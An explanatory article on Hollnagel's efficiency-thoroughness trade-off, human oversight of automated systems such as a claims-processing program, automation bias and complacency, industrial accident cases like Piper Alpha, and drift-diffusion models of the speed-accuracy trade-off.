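# Efficiency-Thoroughness Trade-Offs in Human Performance and the Oversight of Automation

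## What do efficiency, thoroughness and oversight of automation mean?

The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off is the balance people at work strike between getting a job done and making sure they do it properly. Preparing, checking and reconsidering take time that people also need for the next task. The name comes from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2013), who argues in *The ETTO Principle* that people and organisations practically always make such a trade-off.

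Many organisations let a machine or program do a task and have a person check the result. That person faces a trade-off between checking quickly and checking closely. Human factors researchers, who study how people and technical systems work together, have examined this arrangement for decades, first in control rooms and cockpits and later in hospitals and offices.

### A clerk and a claims program

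Suppose a clerk works for an insurance company. A program processes each claim and proposes paying it in full, paying it in part, or refusing it. The clerk approves or changes each proposal. Her manager wants her to close a hundred claims a day without letting any wrong decisions reach customers.

Efficiency means reaching a stated objective with as few resources as possible. *Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (Hounsgaard, 2018) lists the resources as time, materials, money, mental and physical effort, and the number of people, and requires only that the result be "good enough to be accepted". The clerk is efficient if she closes her hundred claims quickly and without exhausting herself.

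Thoroughness means making sure, before and during an activity, that the conditions exist for it to succeed without unwanted side effects. For an insurance claim, that includes confirming that the policy was in force on the day of the accident, that it covers this kind of damage, and that the amount matches the repair bill. Taking more time does not by itself make the work thorough. A clerk who looks at the program's proposal for ten minutes and then approves it without making these checks has been neither efficient nor thorough.

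Hounsgaard, who works on quality and patient safety in Danish health care, describes a real case in which efficiency conflicted with thoroughness. A general practitioner read only the headings of CT scan reports, which left him more time for other patients and, in his experience, normally worked. He expected the heading to list every finding. But the hospital staff, following their own agreed procedure, included only the main finding about the suspected cancer in the heading and left out incidental findings, some of which might need treatment.

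The clerk is an overseer, the person whom the organisation expects to notice and correct an automated system's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides this work into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the overseer can recognise a problem, and intervention requires that she has the authority, means and time to do something about it. A clerk who spots wrong refusals but cannot reverse them can monitor but not intervene. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), calls human involvement "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, so a clerk who approves whatever appears on the screen does not provide effective oversight.

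Checking an output means comparing it with evidence other than the output itself. The clerk checks a proposal when she opens the file and compares the proposal with the policy, the photographs and the invoice. Rereading the program's own summary of the claim is not a check, since the summary can repeat the mistake that produced the wrong proposal. Each check takes time and effort.

Reliability is the share of cases in which the automated system is right. If 950 of 1,000 proposals are correct, the program's reliability is 95%. Some of the other 50 may be easy to notice. For example, the payment system rejects a transfer to an account that does not exist, and somebody has to look into it. Others are silent errors, which produce no alarm, failed test or other visible sign. If the program files a storm damage claim under flood damage and proposes refusing it, the proposal looks exactly like a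 correct refusal. Only a check or a complaint from the customer will reveal the error.

### The four outcomes of a check

A proposal is either right or wrong, and the clerk either approves it or changes it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented month in which a careful clerk handles 1,000 proposals from a program with 95% reliability. For simplicity, every wrong proposal she changes ends up right.

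| | Proposal wrong (50 cases) | Proposal right (950 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk changes it | Error caught: 40 | Correct output wrongly changed: 40 |
| Clerk approves it | Error missed: 10 | Correct output accepted: 910 |

She makes 950 correct decisions out of 1,000, an accuracy of 95%. She corrected 40 wrong proposals and left 910 correct ones alone. A colleague who approves all 1,000 proposals without opening a file also gets 950 right, so their overall accuracy is the same. But the careful clerk's catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that she corrects, is 80%, while her colleague's is zero.

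The arithmetic behind this is short. Write *r* for the program's reliability, *a* for the share of correct proposals that the clerk accepts, and *c* for her catch rate. Then

overall accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *c*.

At 95% reliability, the catch rate has a weight of 0.05, so raising it from 0% to 100% adds five percentage points to overall accuracy. One extra point of *a* offsets a loss of *r* / (1 − *r*) points of *c*, which is 19 points here and more when the program is more reliable. A manager who rewards overall accuracy will therefore reward clerks for leaving proposals alone, and more strongly so with a better program.

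An experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows how this can mislead. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with AI advice that was right in exactly 75% of cases. One group saw only the overall advice, and 61.8% of its decisions were correct. Another group also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical data alone, with explanations, and got 66.9% right. This higher accuracy does not show better oversight, because the second group accepted correct advice more often (77.4% of the time versus 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%).

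That last change was too small to distinguish from chance across the experiment's four groups. When Mishra and colleagues pooled the groups, participants who saw the separate conclusions had a catch rate of 35.8%, compared with 41.9% for those who did not, a difference that was narrowly statistically significant. A participant who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 75%, better than either pooled group, without catching any errors.

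In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse the overseer's task with signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception. The theory treats a person's ability to tell signals from noise separately from her readiness to report a signal. A clerk who only becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also reject more correct proposals. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct proposals, she has to get better at telling the two apart. The used-car buyers became more trusting but showed no sign of having become better judges.

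### Complacency and automation bias

One way errors get past overseers is complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than the situation calls for, so that its failures go unnoticed or are noticed late. Suppose the clerk used to open the file for one claim in ten, but over the months drifted to one in a hundred because the program's proposals were nearly always right. Then the insurer raises its deductible, the part of a loss that customers bear themselves, and nobody updates the program. Every payout is now too high, and she doesn't notice for three weeks.

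*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency by three conditions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. The standard is the difficult part, because a clerk who samples claims at a sensible rate will still miss some errors, and a missed error alone does not show that she was complacent. There is a fairly good case that the clerk in the example was complacent, because a change in the rules is an obvious reason to check more often. Researchers who run experiments on monitoring have to set such a standard before they can judge anyone complacent.

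Automation bias is relying on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Mosier and colleagues called it a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and *Michael is better than Mehmet* adopts their definition for hiring software. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, here something like "the program has dealt with it, so it is fine". The shortcut can fail in two ways.

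An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, an insurance claims program shows a warning when it detects possible fraud. A customer submits the same garage invoice for two different accidents, and no warning appears. The clerk approves the second payment because she relies on the program instead of checking the file herself, where she would have seen both copies.

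A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, a program proposes refusing a claim because the policy has lapsed, but the file contains the receipt for the renewal. The clerk refuses the claim anyway.

Both kinds occurred in an experiment on prescribing software, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect support, which included missing and false alerts, raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without alerts.

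Complacency and automation bias overlap, and writers do not always distinguish them. Complacency concerns how often the clerk checks, while automation bias concerns what she treats as evidence when she decides. She can open every file and still be biased if she is looking for support for what the screen shows.

### Relying too much and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, at the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, named the ways people and automation go wrong together. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped.

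Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. In the example of misuse, the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the example of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of their potential benefit. The clerk does the same if she reworks every claim by hand because she once saw the program make a silly mistake. She loses hours, and her results include wrongly changed decisions, shown in the top right cell of the table.

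False alarms commonly cause disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the target condition is. If 50 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, a program that flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and only 4% of the honest ones produces 45 correct warnings and 398 false ones. About nine warnings in ten are then false, and a clerk who learns from this experience to click them away will also dismiss warnings of real fraud.

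A person can also trust an alarm and distrust its silence, or the reverse. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, use "reliance" for taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, and "compliance" for doing what an alarm or recommendation indicates. Missed problems reduce reliance, and false alarms reduce compliance. They warn against treating either behaviour as a measure of trust. Studies have recorded people who reported high trust in an automatic system and then switched to manual control, and people under heavy workload who depended on a poor system they said they distrusted.

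Recent work on AI advice mostly uses "reliance" more broadly, for any acceptance of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter definition of over-reliance, which requires people to record their own answer first and then abandon a correct answer for the AI's incorrect one. Under the looser definition, a clerk who would have wrongly refused the storm claim without help counts as over-relying on a program that proposes refusing it, even though she may just have misread the policy herself. Studies that use different definitions can therefore report different amounts of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

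### Bainbridge's argument

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for automating functions without regard to the effect on human performance, which makes the operator's job a by-product of the automation. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained the problems with such a job in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, and from flight decks.

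She begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and would like to remove him. The designer automates the tasks he knows how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, takes over or calls someone who can.

People are bad at sustained monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators log the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

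Oversight is harder still when the machine makes decisions. A computer can weigh more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, so the person cannot follow its work as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Yet if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see what basis the person has for judging the result. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) makes the same point about AI, with medical diagnosis as an example, though it also cites cases in which human operators identified a system's errors.

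Taking over is no easier, because it requires skills that the automation has left unused. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used. An operator also needs a current mental picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one. Someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time, and needs more skill than on an ordinary day because something unusual has happened.

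Bainbridge's paper is an argument built on other people's studies, and parts of it fit a control room better than an office. The clerk gets a new claim every few minutes, rather than watching a dial that never moves. The evidence is in the file, and she can usually take an extra ten minutes without putting anyone in danger. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Whether the "impossible task" is impossible for the clerk depends on the claim. Comparing a sum with an invoice is easy however the program arrived at it, but judging whether a pattern of small claims amounts to fraud may not be.

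Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. The same loss of skill could happen at the claims desk. A clerk who decided claims by hand for ten years before the program arrived knows what a padded repair bill looks like, but a successor who has only approved the program's proposals has had little chance to learn.

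## What does the efficiency-thoroughness principle claim?

Hollnagel's principle concerns how much of a job people do when more work is waiting. It applies to any job, including the one that automation leaves to people, which Bainbridge doubted they could do. Most of Hollnagel's examples involve no automation.

### The principle and its wording

Erik Hollnagel and Fiona Macleod (2019), in the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, define thoroughness as carrying out an activity only if all the necessary and sufficient conditions for its success exist, including time, information, materials, energy, competence and tools. Taken literally, this definition is very demanding, so in practice thoroughness is a matter of degree.

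The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) principle is that people and organisations trade off the resources they use to prepare for an activity against those they use to do it. They favour thoroughness when safety and quality matter most, and efficiency when output matters most. Hollnagel infers that nobody can maximise both at once, and that an activity is unlikely to succeed without a minimum of each. For example, an insurance clerk will leave other claims undecided if they study one all week, and will eventually pay a false claim if they approve everything unread.

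People cannot maximize efficiency and thoroughness at the same time, because their time is limited. But being more thorough does not always reduce efficiency. For example, an insurer that shows the policy and the invoice side by side may help its clerks check more claims in less time.

Hollnagel's wording varies in strength. In his 2009 book, also called *The ETTO Principle*, he writes that people "frequently – or always" have to make the trade-off, according to a passage copied out by a reader, mamund (2014). In his later slides he writes "practically always". "Frequently" is enough for most of his argument and allows for exceptions, whereas one clear counterexample would refute "always".

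The term is older than the book. In *Failures and ETTO*, the blogger Jack Vinson quoted Hollnagel's web page on the trade-off in January 2006. Baxter, in *Resilience Engineering*, sees the principle mainly as a way of bringing a lot of similar work under one heading, rather than as a new discovery.

### Why people adjust their work

The argument for the principle starts from the limits of instructions. Hollnagel (2010), in *Resilience Engineering*, calls a system intractable if nobody fully knows how it works, describing it takes a great many details, and it changes before anyone can finish the description. Work in such a system is underspecified, meaning that no set of instructions fits every situation, so people adapt procedures and tools to the conditions they find. Their adjustments are approximate because they always have limited time, staff and information for working out the best adaptation.

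Underspecified work also gives people a reason to hurry when nobody is rushing them. Someone who cannot predict how long a task will take, or when the next interruption will come, benefits from finishing early. In a passage that mamund (2014) transcribed, Hollnagel values the spare time as a buffer against unexpected demands and a chance to think about the work. People who save time by preparing less may therefore spend some of it thinking.

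Hollnagel gives an example from air traffic control at Frankfurt. The standard wording of one message to an arriving aircraft takes about 4.7 seconds, and a clipped version without words such as "cleared" and "approved" takes about 3.0. Each arrival needs about 14 transmissions, so 50 arrivals an hour need about 700. If every transmission took 4.7 seconds, controllers would be talking for 55 minutes of each hour, not counting the pilots' readbacks. At 3.0 seconds, it would be 35 minutes. The clipped wording departs from the standard, but it is hard to see how controllers could handle peak traffic without such shortcuts.

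Hollnagel uses "work as imagined" for people's assumptions about how they or others should do a job, and "work as done" for how they actually do it. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017), he observes that people easily correct wrong ideas about their own work because they soon notice the mismatch. Planners who write procedures for others to follow at another time and place get little of this feedback. He accepts that makers of computer chips and medicines can come close to fully controlled conditions, at considerable cost, but thinks most industries cannot.

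Hounsgaard studied a Danish spine centre whose procedure sorted incoming patients into two categories, "urgent" and "normal". The six physicians who did the sorting also used "urgent +", "urgent ++" and "urgent +++", and sometimes one walked over to tell the secretary that a case really was urgent. Each believed that the other five followed the procedure and needed no extra categories.

Hollnagel recommends finding out what shapes the work and keeping its variation within acceptable limits. He would neither force practice to match the plan nor simply rewrite the plan to match practice, because practice keeps changing.

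### The same adjustments behind success and failure

Hollnagel's boldest claim is that the adjustments that usually make work succeed also explain why it occasionally fails. He illustrates it with a circular-saw operator from a 1931 book on industrial accidents. The operator had been told to push boards past the blade with a stick, but he used his fingers, which saved him picking up the stick and putting it down. He did this about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, before he lost his thumb.

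He believed from experience that the method was safe, but that experience was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because a person using a shortcut that rarely fails gets almost no warning. If each cut carried a 1 in 1,500 risk of injury, more than a third of workers would still get through 1,500 cuts unhurt.

EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a 2013 white paper from the European air traffic organisation, bases an approach to safety on the principle's claim. Safety-I defines safety as having as few things as possible go wrong. Under this approach, investigators look for failures and remove their causes, and managers tend to see people as a hazard. Safety-II defines safety as having as many things as possible go right. Managers see people as a resource because they adapt when conditions change, and investigators study ordinary work as well as accidents. If one event in 10,000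 goes wrong, an investigator who looks only at failures ignores the 9,999 that go right.

EUROCONTROL recommends combining the two approaches and keeping most existing methods. That seems sensible, because ordinary work on its own does not explain an accident. The saw operator's 1,500 safe cuts show why he used his fingers, but not what was different about the last one. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) is much more critical, calling Safety-I a straw man and Safety-II a step backward. The safety psychologist Dominic Cooper has also criticised Safety-II.

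### Causes and rules of thumb

Baxter summarises six causes of the trade-off:

- People are short of resources, especially time, or do not know how much time they have.
- They tend to follow the line of least effort.
- They want to keep something in reserve for the unexpected.
- Colleagues press them to work in a certain way or to meet a deadline.
- The organisation puts safety first in its stated priorities, but in practice wants the work ready on time.
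- Individuals have their own priorities, habits and ambitions.

Individuals seldom choose consciously how much effort to spend. According to Hollnagel and Macleod, the choice usually results from habit, social norms, experience and established practice. Organisations are more likely to decide deliberately, but the people deciding are also short of time.

Hollnagel also collected typical justifications for saving time, which he calls ETTO rules. Hounsgaard lists 17 of them. The table shows how six of them apply to the insurance clerk.

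| ETTO rule | What the clerk might do |
|---|---|
| "It looks fine" | She approves a proposal after a glance at the screen. |
| "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" | She leaves the file closed because the program is nearly always right. |
| "It has been checked earlier by someone else" | She assumes that a colleague verified the invoice. |
| "It will be checked later by someone else" | She leaves doubtful cases for the auditors to find. |
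| "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y" | She sees water in the photographs and accepts "flood" as the cause. |
| "If you don't say anything, I won't either" | She and a colleague both open fewer files than the manual requires. |

People also save time in these ways when they have more information than they can process. *Invisible Trade-Offs and Visible Consequences* (Hollnagel, 2019) describes a series of increasingly drastic responses. People begin by skimming everything, then ignore some kinds of information, then sort the rest crudely into "important" and "unimportant". If that is not enough, they put things off, drop them, call in help or escape from the situation. People make such small trade-offs all day and the work goes well, so they stop noticing them.

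A machine makes the trade-off only if its designers built it in. Hollnagel adds, in another passage quoted by mamund (2014), that the machine's version is algorithmic, while people use rules of thumb. A claims program that examines every invoice above a fixed sum will still do so on a busy Friday afternoon, when the clerk may not.

The rules about other people's checks are risky in combination. The general practitioner who read only the headings of CT scan reports was relying on the hospital's headings, which left out incidental findings. The physicians at the spine centre, who handled the same patients, were supposed to assess the scan before admission, but Hounsgaard found that they normally looked only at the practitioner's referral and the patient's age. They had to assess every referral on the day it arrived, and they pointed out that the hospital and the practitioner had both checked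 the scan already. All of them could therefore miss an incidental finding while believing that somebody had dealt with it.

Hounsgaard presents this as a risk in the workflow, not as an accident. Patient Safety Solutions' *ETTO's* (2009) recounts a case from Hollnagel's book in which a similar gap did harm. Several physicians treating an injured patient concentrated on the head injury, each assuming the others were attending to everything else, and they missed a dislocated hip. The joint lost its blood supply, and the patient eventually needed a hip replacement.

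Suppose two clerks check the same claims independently and each misses 20% of the errors. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If each relaxes because the other is there and misses half the errors, together they miss 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, which is more than the 20% that one careful clerk would miss alone.

### Piper Alpha and the second permit

In 1988 a fire and explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 165 men on board and two rescuers. The accident followed the restart of a pump that was still under maintenance. The platform had a permit-to-work system partly to prevent such restarts. In this system, written permits record who may work on which equipment.

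The procedure required maintenance supervisors to meet the operations staff at the end of the shift to discuss unfinished jobs. But the lead production operators were then handing over to the next crew, which took priority. So the supervisors signed all copies of their permits and left them on the lead operator's desk for him to read later. Hollnagel and Macleod take these details from Lord Cullen's public inquiry, and comment that people often write procedures as if those who must follow them had unlimited time or no other duties.

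Both groups had a good reason. The supervisors saved themselves a wait, and the operators gave their attention to the incoming crew. Leaving the permits on the desk would do no harm on any day when someone read them before restarting equipment. But the supervisors gave up a conversation in which an operator could have asked about the state of a job. Blaming the disaster on this one habit would be too simple, because the inquiry found several departures from the permit procedure, as well as dissatisfaction with the information that crews passed on at shift handover.

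In Hollnagel and Macleod's other case, from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, a single supervisor issued a permit for hot work (work that produces heat or sparks) on a new pipeline in a trench. Later, while he was busy on a plant some distance away, someone asked him for a second permit to remove a slip plate (a metal plate that blocks a pipe) from a connecting line. He judged that the two jobs were far enough apart and issued the permit without going back to the site.

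Rain had left pools of water in the trench. When the workers removed the plate, a few litres of liquid hydrocarbon ran out and spread across the water. The hot work 20 metres away ignited it, and the fire killed the man who was opening the pipe.

The supervisor considered the danger, but he judged it from memory, and rain had since changed the site. Twenty metres may well have been enough on dry ground. Hollnagel and Macleod accept that he may have set the wrong priority, but add that employers constantly ask people to handle several priorities at once. They doubt that more staff would always help, since somebody still has to understand how the jobs affect each other. A visit would have given him a chance to see the water, but it was hard to know that this permit, out of all those he issued, needed one.

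### Where to be thorough

Hollnagel proposes insisting on thoroughness where work passes from one part of a system to another, if that transition is critical to both productivity and safety. In a passage that mamund (2014) transcribed, he warns that requiring everyone to be thorough all the time would devastate productivity without necessarily improving safety, and mentions work-to-rule, in which employees follow every regulation to the letter. Letting everyone put efficiency first would be just as unwise.

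The end of a shift on Piper Alpha was such a transition. Another occurred in a cancer case from his book, which Patient Safety Solutions also recounts. An oncologist scheduled chemotherapy for stomach cancer before the final pathology report was ready. The report apparently arrived before treatment began, but nobody noticed that it gave a different diagnosis, lymphoma. The pathologist's finding was in small type on the second page, while the oncologist's diagnosis was in large type on the first. The patient received the wrong chemotherapy and died after five months. If pathologists had to telephone whenever their finding contradicted the doctor's, they would spend a few extra minutes on only a small share of cases.

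Hollnagel uses the term thoroughness-efficiency trade-off, or TETO, for being thorough now in order to be efficient later. *Principle 7. Trade-offs* (EUROCONTROL, 2014) adds that people can switch successfully to a faster way of working only if someone was thorough beforehand. For example, a clerk who spends a morning learning new policy terms can then decide routine claims quickly for months. Thoroughness and efficiency compete for her time that morning but support each other afterwards.

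However, the person who spends the time is not always the one who saves it. The pathologist makes the phone call, and the oncologist and the patient benefit. Pathologists have a reason not to call if their manager measures them only by the number of reports they finish.

### The ETTO fallacy

The ETTO fallacy is to require people to be efficient and thorough at the same time. Hollnagel puts it more exactly as requiring them to be thorough "when with hindsight it was wrong to be efficient". For example, a manager might praise the clerk all year for closing a hundred claims a day, then ask why she did not open the file when she pays the same garage invoice twice. If she had opened every file, she would have missed her target, and the manager would have asked about that instead.

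The fallacy is tempting because an investigator knows which case went wrong. The clerk had thousands of claims in front of her, and nothing marked this one as different. To judge her fairly, the investigator has to ask what she could have known at the time and how she handled similar claims that turned out well.

Hollnagel goes further and writes that making the trade-off is "never wrong in itself". That is reasonable if he means that people cannot avoid trade-offs, but a particular trade-off can still be bad by the standards that applied when it was made. The saw operator, for example, had a push stick and instructions to use it, and the blade was in front of him. Whether a shortcut was reasonable depends on how likely an error was, how much harm it could do and how long the check would have taken. The ETTO principle includes no method for weighing these factors, so an investigator can use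 it to understand why someone took a shortcut but needs another standard to decide whether they should have.

### Satisficing and drift

Hollnagel's principle resembles what the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon called "satisficing" in the 1950s, which means looking at options one by one and choosing the first that meets a minimum standard instead of searching for the best. Simon argued that people do this because they have limited information and limited capacity to process it, which is close to Hollnagel's reason for approximate adjustment. But Simon was describing how people choose between options, while Hollnagel applies the idea to any activity that needs preparation, such as when a clerk stops reading a file because she has seen enough to decide.

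In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation for why people's standard for "good enough" might fall over the years. He pictured work inside three boundaries. Beyond one the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy by demanding more output for less money, and workers try to avoid overload by looking for easier methods. Both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. People may not see how close they are to it, because a well-protected system has several defences and breaching one usually has no visible effect.

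Alex Bristol, head of the Swiss air navigation company skyguide, describes something similar in HindSight's *Goal Conflicts and Trade-Offs* (2019). When he joined, he came to believe that skyguide had cut the safety margins at Zurich Airport too far over the years, especially because of political pressure over noise. The operation was still tolerably safe. With the agreement of its partners at the airport, skyguide gave up some capacity and brought back night-time calibration flights. Bristol notes that such drift is hard to see from inside and that a newcomer is well placed to question it.

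Rasmussen's model adds that the balance in Hollnagel's principle tends to shift toward efficiency. People can shift it either way, but saving time brings a benefit the same day, while the harm from a skipped check may come years later or never. The clerk who went from opening one file in ten to one in a hundred need never have decided to take a large risk, because she checked only slightly less each week and nothing went wrong.

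## Why does a more careful judgement usually take longer?

Hollnagel and Rasmussen both treat care as something that takes time. Psychologists call the tendency of quicker judgements to contain more errors the speed-accuracy trade-off, and they have measured it in very simple judgements. In 1911 Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found an orderly relation between how long they took and how often they were right. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) describes this as the first demonstration of such a relation for choices.

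Rats also show a trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* (2026), rats watched lights flash on their left and right and earned a reward for choosing the side where flashes were more likely. They could answer at any time. Over more than 514,000 trials, most of the 32 rats were more accurate when they waited longer to answer.

### Noisy evidence and a threshold

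Many laboratories now use a cloud of dots in which most move at random while a few drift together to the left or right. The participant presses a key to indicate that direction when she is ready.

The drift-diffusion model describes such a choice as a running score that starts at zero. Each glimpse of the dots moves the score up if it favours one answer and down if it favours the other. The participant answers when the score reaches one of two thresholds, *z* or −*z*. On average the score moves towards the correct answer at a rate *A*, called the drift, but noise of size *c* pushes it up and down at random. If the noise carries it to the wrong threshold first, she makes an error.

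Waiting helps because the drift adds up faster than the noise. After time *t* the drift has moved the score by *A* × *t*, but the accumulated noise is typically about *c* × √*t*, because random pushes partly cancel out. If *A* and *c* are both 1, drift and noise are equally large after one unit of time. After four units, the drift has contributed 4 and the noise about 2.

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), give the results for a person who may answer whenever she likes:

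error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2*Az*/*c*²))

mean decision time = (*z*/*A*) × tanh(*Az*/*c*²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so with a high threshold the decision takes about *z*/*A*, the time it would take without noise. The table shows four cases, all with *c* = 1.

| Drift *A* | Threshold *z* | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 27% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |
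| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8% | 0.48 |

In the first three rows, each further gain in accuracy takes more time. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 removes 15 errors per 100 decisions and adds 0.53 time units to each decision. Raising it from 1 to 2 removes only 10 more errors and adds 1.17 units. A threshold of 3 would remove another 1.5 errors and add 1.06 units. At high thresholds, each extra unit of time divides the odds of an error by about seven, so the same wait removes fewer errors when there are fewer left.

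### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

A performance frontier consists of the best combinations of speed and accuracy available with given skills, tools and organisation. The first three rows of the table lie on the same frontier. Nobody can do better with the same evidence, because the model uses a procedure that needs the least time on average for a given error rate. Barnard and Wald developed that procedure independently during the Second World War. An inspector could use it to decide, after checking each item in a batch, whether she had seen enough to accept or reject the batch.

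Someone who changes only her threshold moves along the frontier, so she can become more accurate only by taking longer. The fourth row lies on a different frontier because the drift has doubled. It has the same threshold as the second row, but errors fall from 12% to 1.8% and decision time falls from 0.76 units to 0.48. The clerk might get such a gain from a better screen layout or from training in where to look. She could use it to work faster, make fewer errors, or do some of both.

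In *Reward Pays the Cost of Noise Reduction in Motor and Cognitive Control* (2015), money improved both speed and accuracy. The 39 participants had to look at a target and ignore a distractor. When they could earn 50 pence, they reacted in 271 milliseconds on average, compared with 281 without a reward, a small gain of about 4%. They also looked at the distractor less often. In the model, less noise combined with a lower threshold would produce both improvements. Less noise alone would reduce errors but make decisions take longer.

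Telling the two kinds of movement apart takes more than one measurement. Heitz describes an experiment he ran with Engle, in which people with high and low working memory capacity had to identify the middle letter in strings such as HHSHH, with deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups were close to guessing when they answered very fast, and both reached similar accuracy when they had enough time. In between, the high-capacity group gained accuracy faster. A test at a single speed could have shown a clear difference between the groups or almost none.

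A manager comparing two clerks faces the same problem. If one closes 120 claims a day with 5% errors and the other closes 90 with 2%, the first may be less skilled, or she may just have a lower threshold for deciding. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* (2020) explains that neither speed nor accuracy alone measures ability, because both also depend on how a person trades one for the other.

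Differences in difficulty between cases also obscure the link between time and accuracy. Suppose the second row of the table describes a hard claim and the fourth an easy one. The clerk uses the same threshold for both, but she takes longer over the hard claim and gets it wrong more often. Her records would show more errors among her slow decisions, even though spending more time on any of them would have made her more likely to get it right.

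### The threshold that earns the most

In most experiments, participants are told to be both fast and accurate, but not where to set the threshold. The psychologist Ward Edwards, quoted by Heitz, joked that "a computing machine would reject as insoluble a problem presented with such instructions". The instruction is the laboratory version of what Hollnagel calls the ETTO fallacy. *Time-varying decision boundaries* (2017) adds that researchers cannot work out the best strategy for participants who follow it, because the participants have not been told what to maximise.

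Gold and Shadlen proposed a definite goal in 2002, the reward rate, which is the number of correct answers per unit of time. The total time includes the decision itself, the time for seeing the dots and pressing the key, the pause before the next question and any extra delay after an error. Let *D* be the sum of everything except the decision time, with the error delay counted in full. The best threshold then satisfies

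exp(2*Az*/*c*²) − 1 = 2(*A*/*c*)² × (*D* − *z*/*A*).

This equation has exactly one solution. With *A* = *c* = 1 and no extra delay after errors, the best threshold is about 0.40 if *D* is 1 and about 1.09 if *D* is 5. The person should therefore accept 31% errors when questions come quickly but only 10% when they come slowly, because a little more time on each answer adds proportionally less to the total time when the wait between questions is long.

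The next table shows correct answers per 100 time units for the three thresholds used earlier. The last column shows correct answers minus errors.

| Threshold *z* | *D* = 1 | *D* = 5 | *D* = 1, errors deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59 | 14.0 | 38 |
| 1 | 50 | 15.3 | 43 |
| 2 | 34 | 14.2 | 33 |

The last column matters for most jobs because a plain reward rate counts an error only as a missed reward. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may also face a complaint, an appeal and a lost customer. Even the modest penalty in the table raises the best of the three thresholds from 0.5 to 1.

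The best decision time also depends on how hard the question is, and it is longest for questions of middling difficulty. If the dots contain no information, waiting is useless and the person should guess at once. If the direction is obvious, she can also answer almost at once. In the model, the longest deliberation takes about a fifth of *D*, and the person is wrong about 18% of the time.

Being somewhat too careful loses fewer correct answers than being somewhat too hasty. With *D* = 5, setting the threshold half a unit above the best one loses about 0.5 correct answers per 100 time units, compared with about 0.9 for setting it half a unit below. A person who is unsure of the best threshold is therefore better off aiming a little high.

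### How close people come to it

People can move their thresholds. In an early experiment that Heitz describes, Fitts gave one point for answers that were both correct and fast. To encourage speed, he took away half a point for correct but slow answers and only a tenth for wrong but fast ones. To encourage accuracy, he swapped the two penalties. Participants became faster or more accurate to match, without any verbal instruction. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* (2025), every participant settled for less evidence when given a stronger incentive to decide quickly. Most of the time they saved came from long decisions about unclear dots, where their accuracy had been close to chance anyway.

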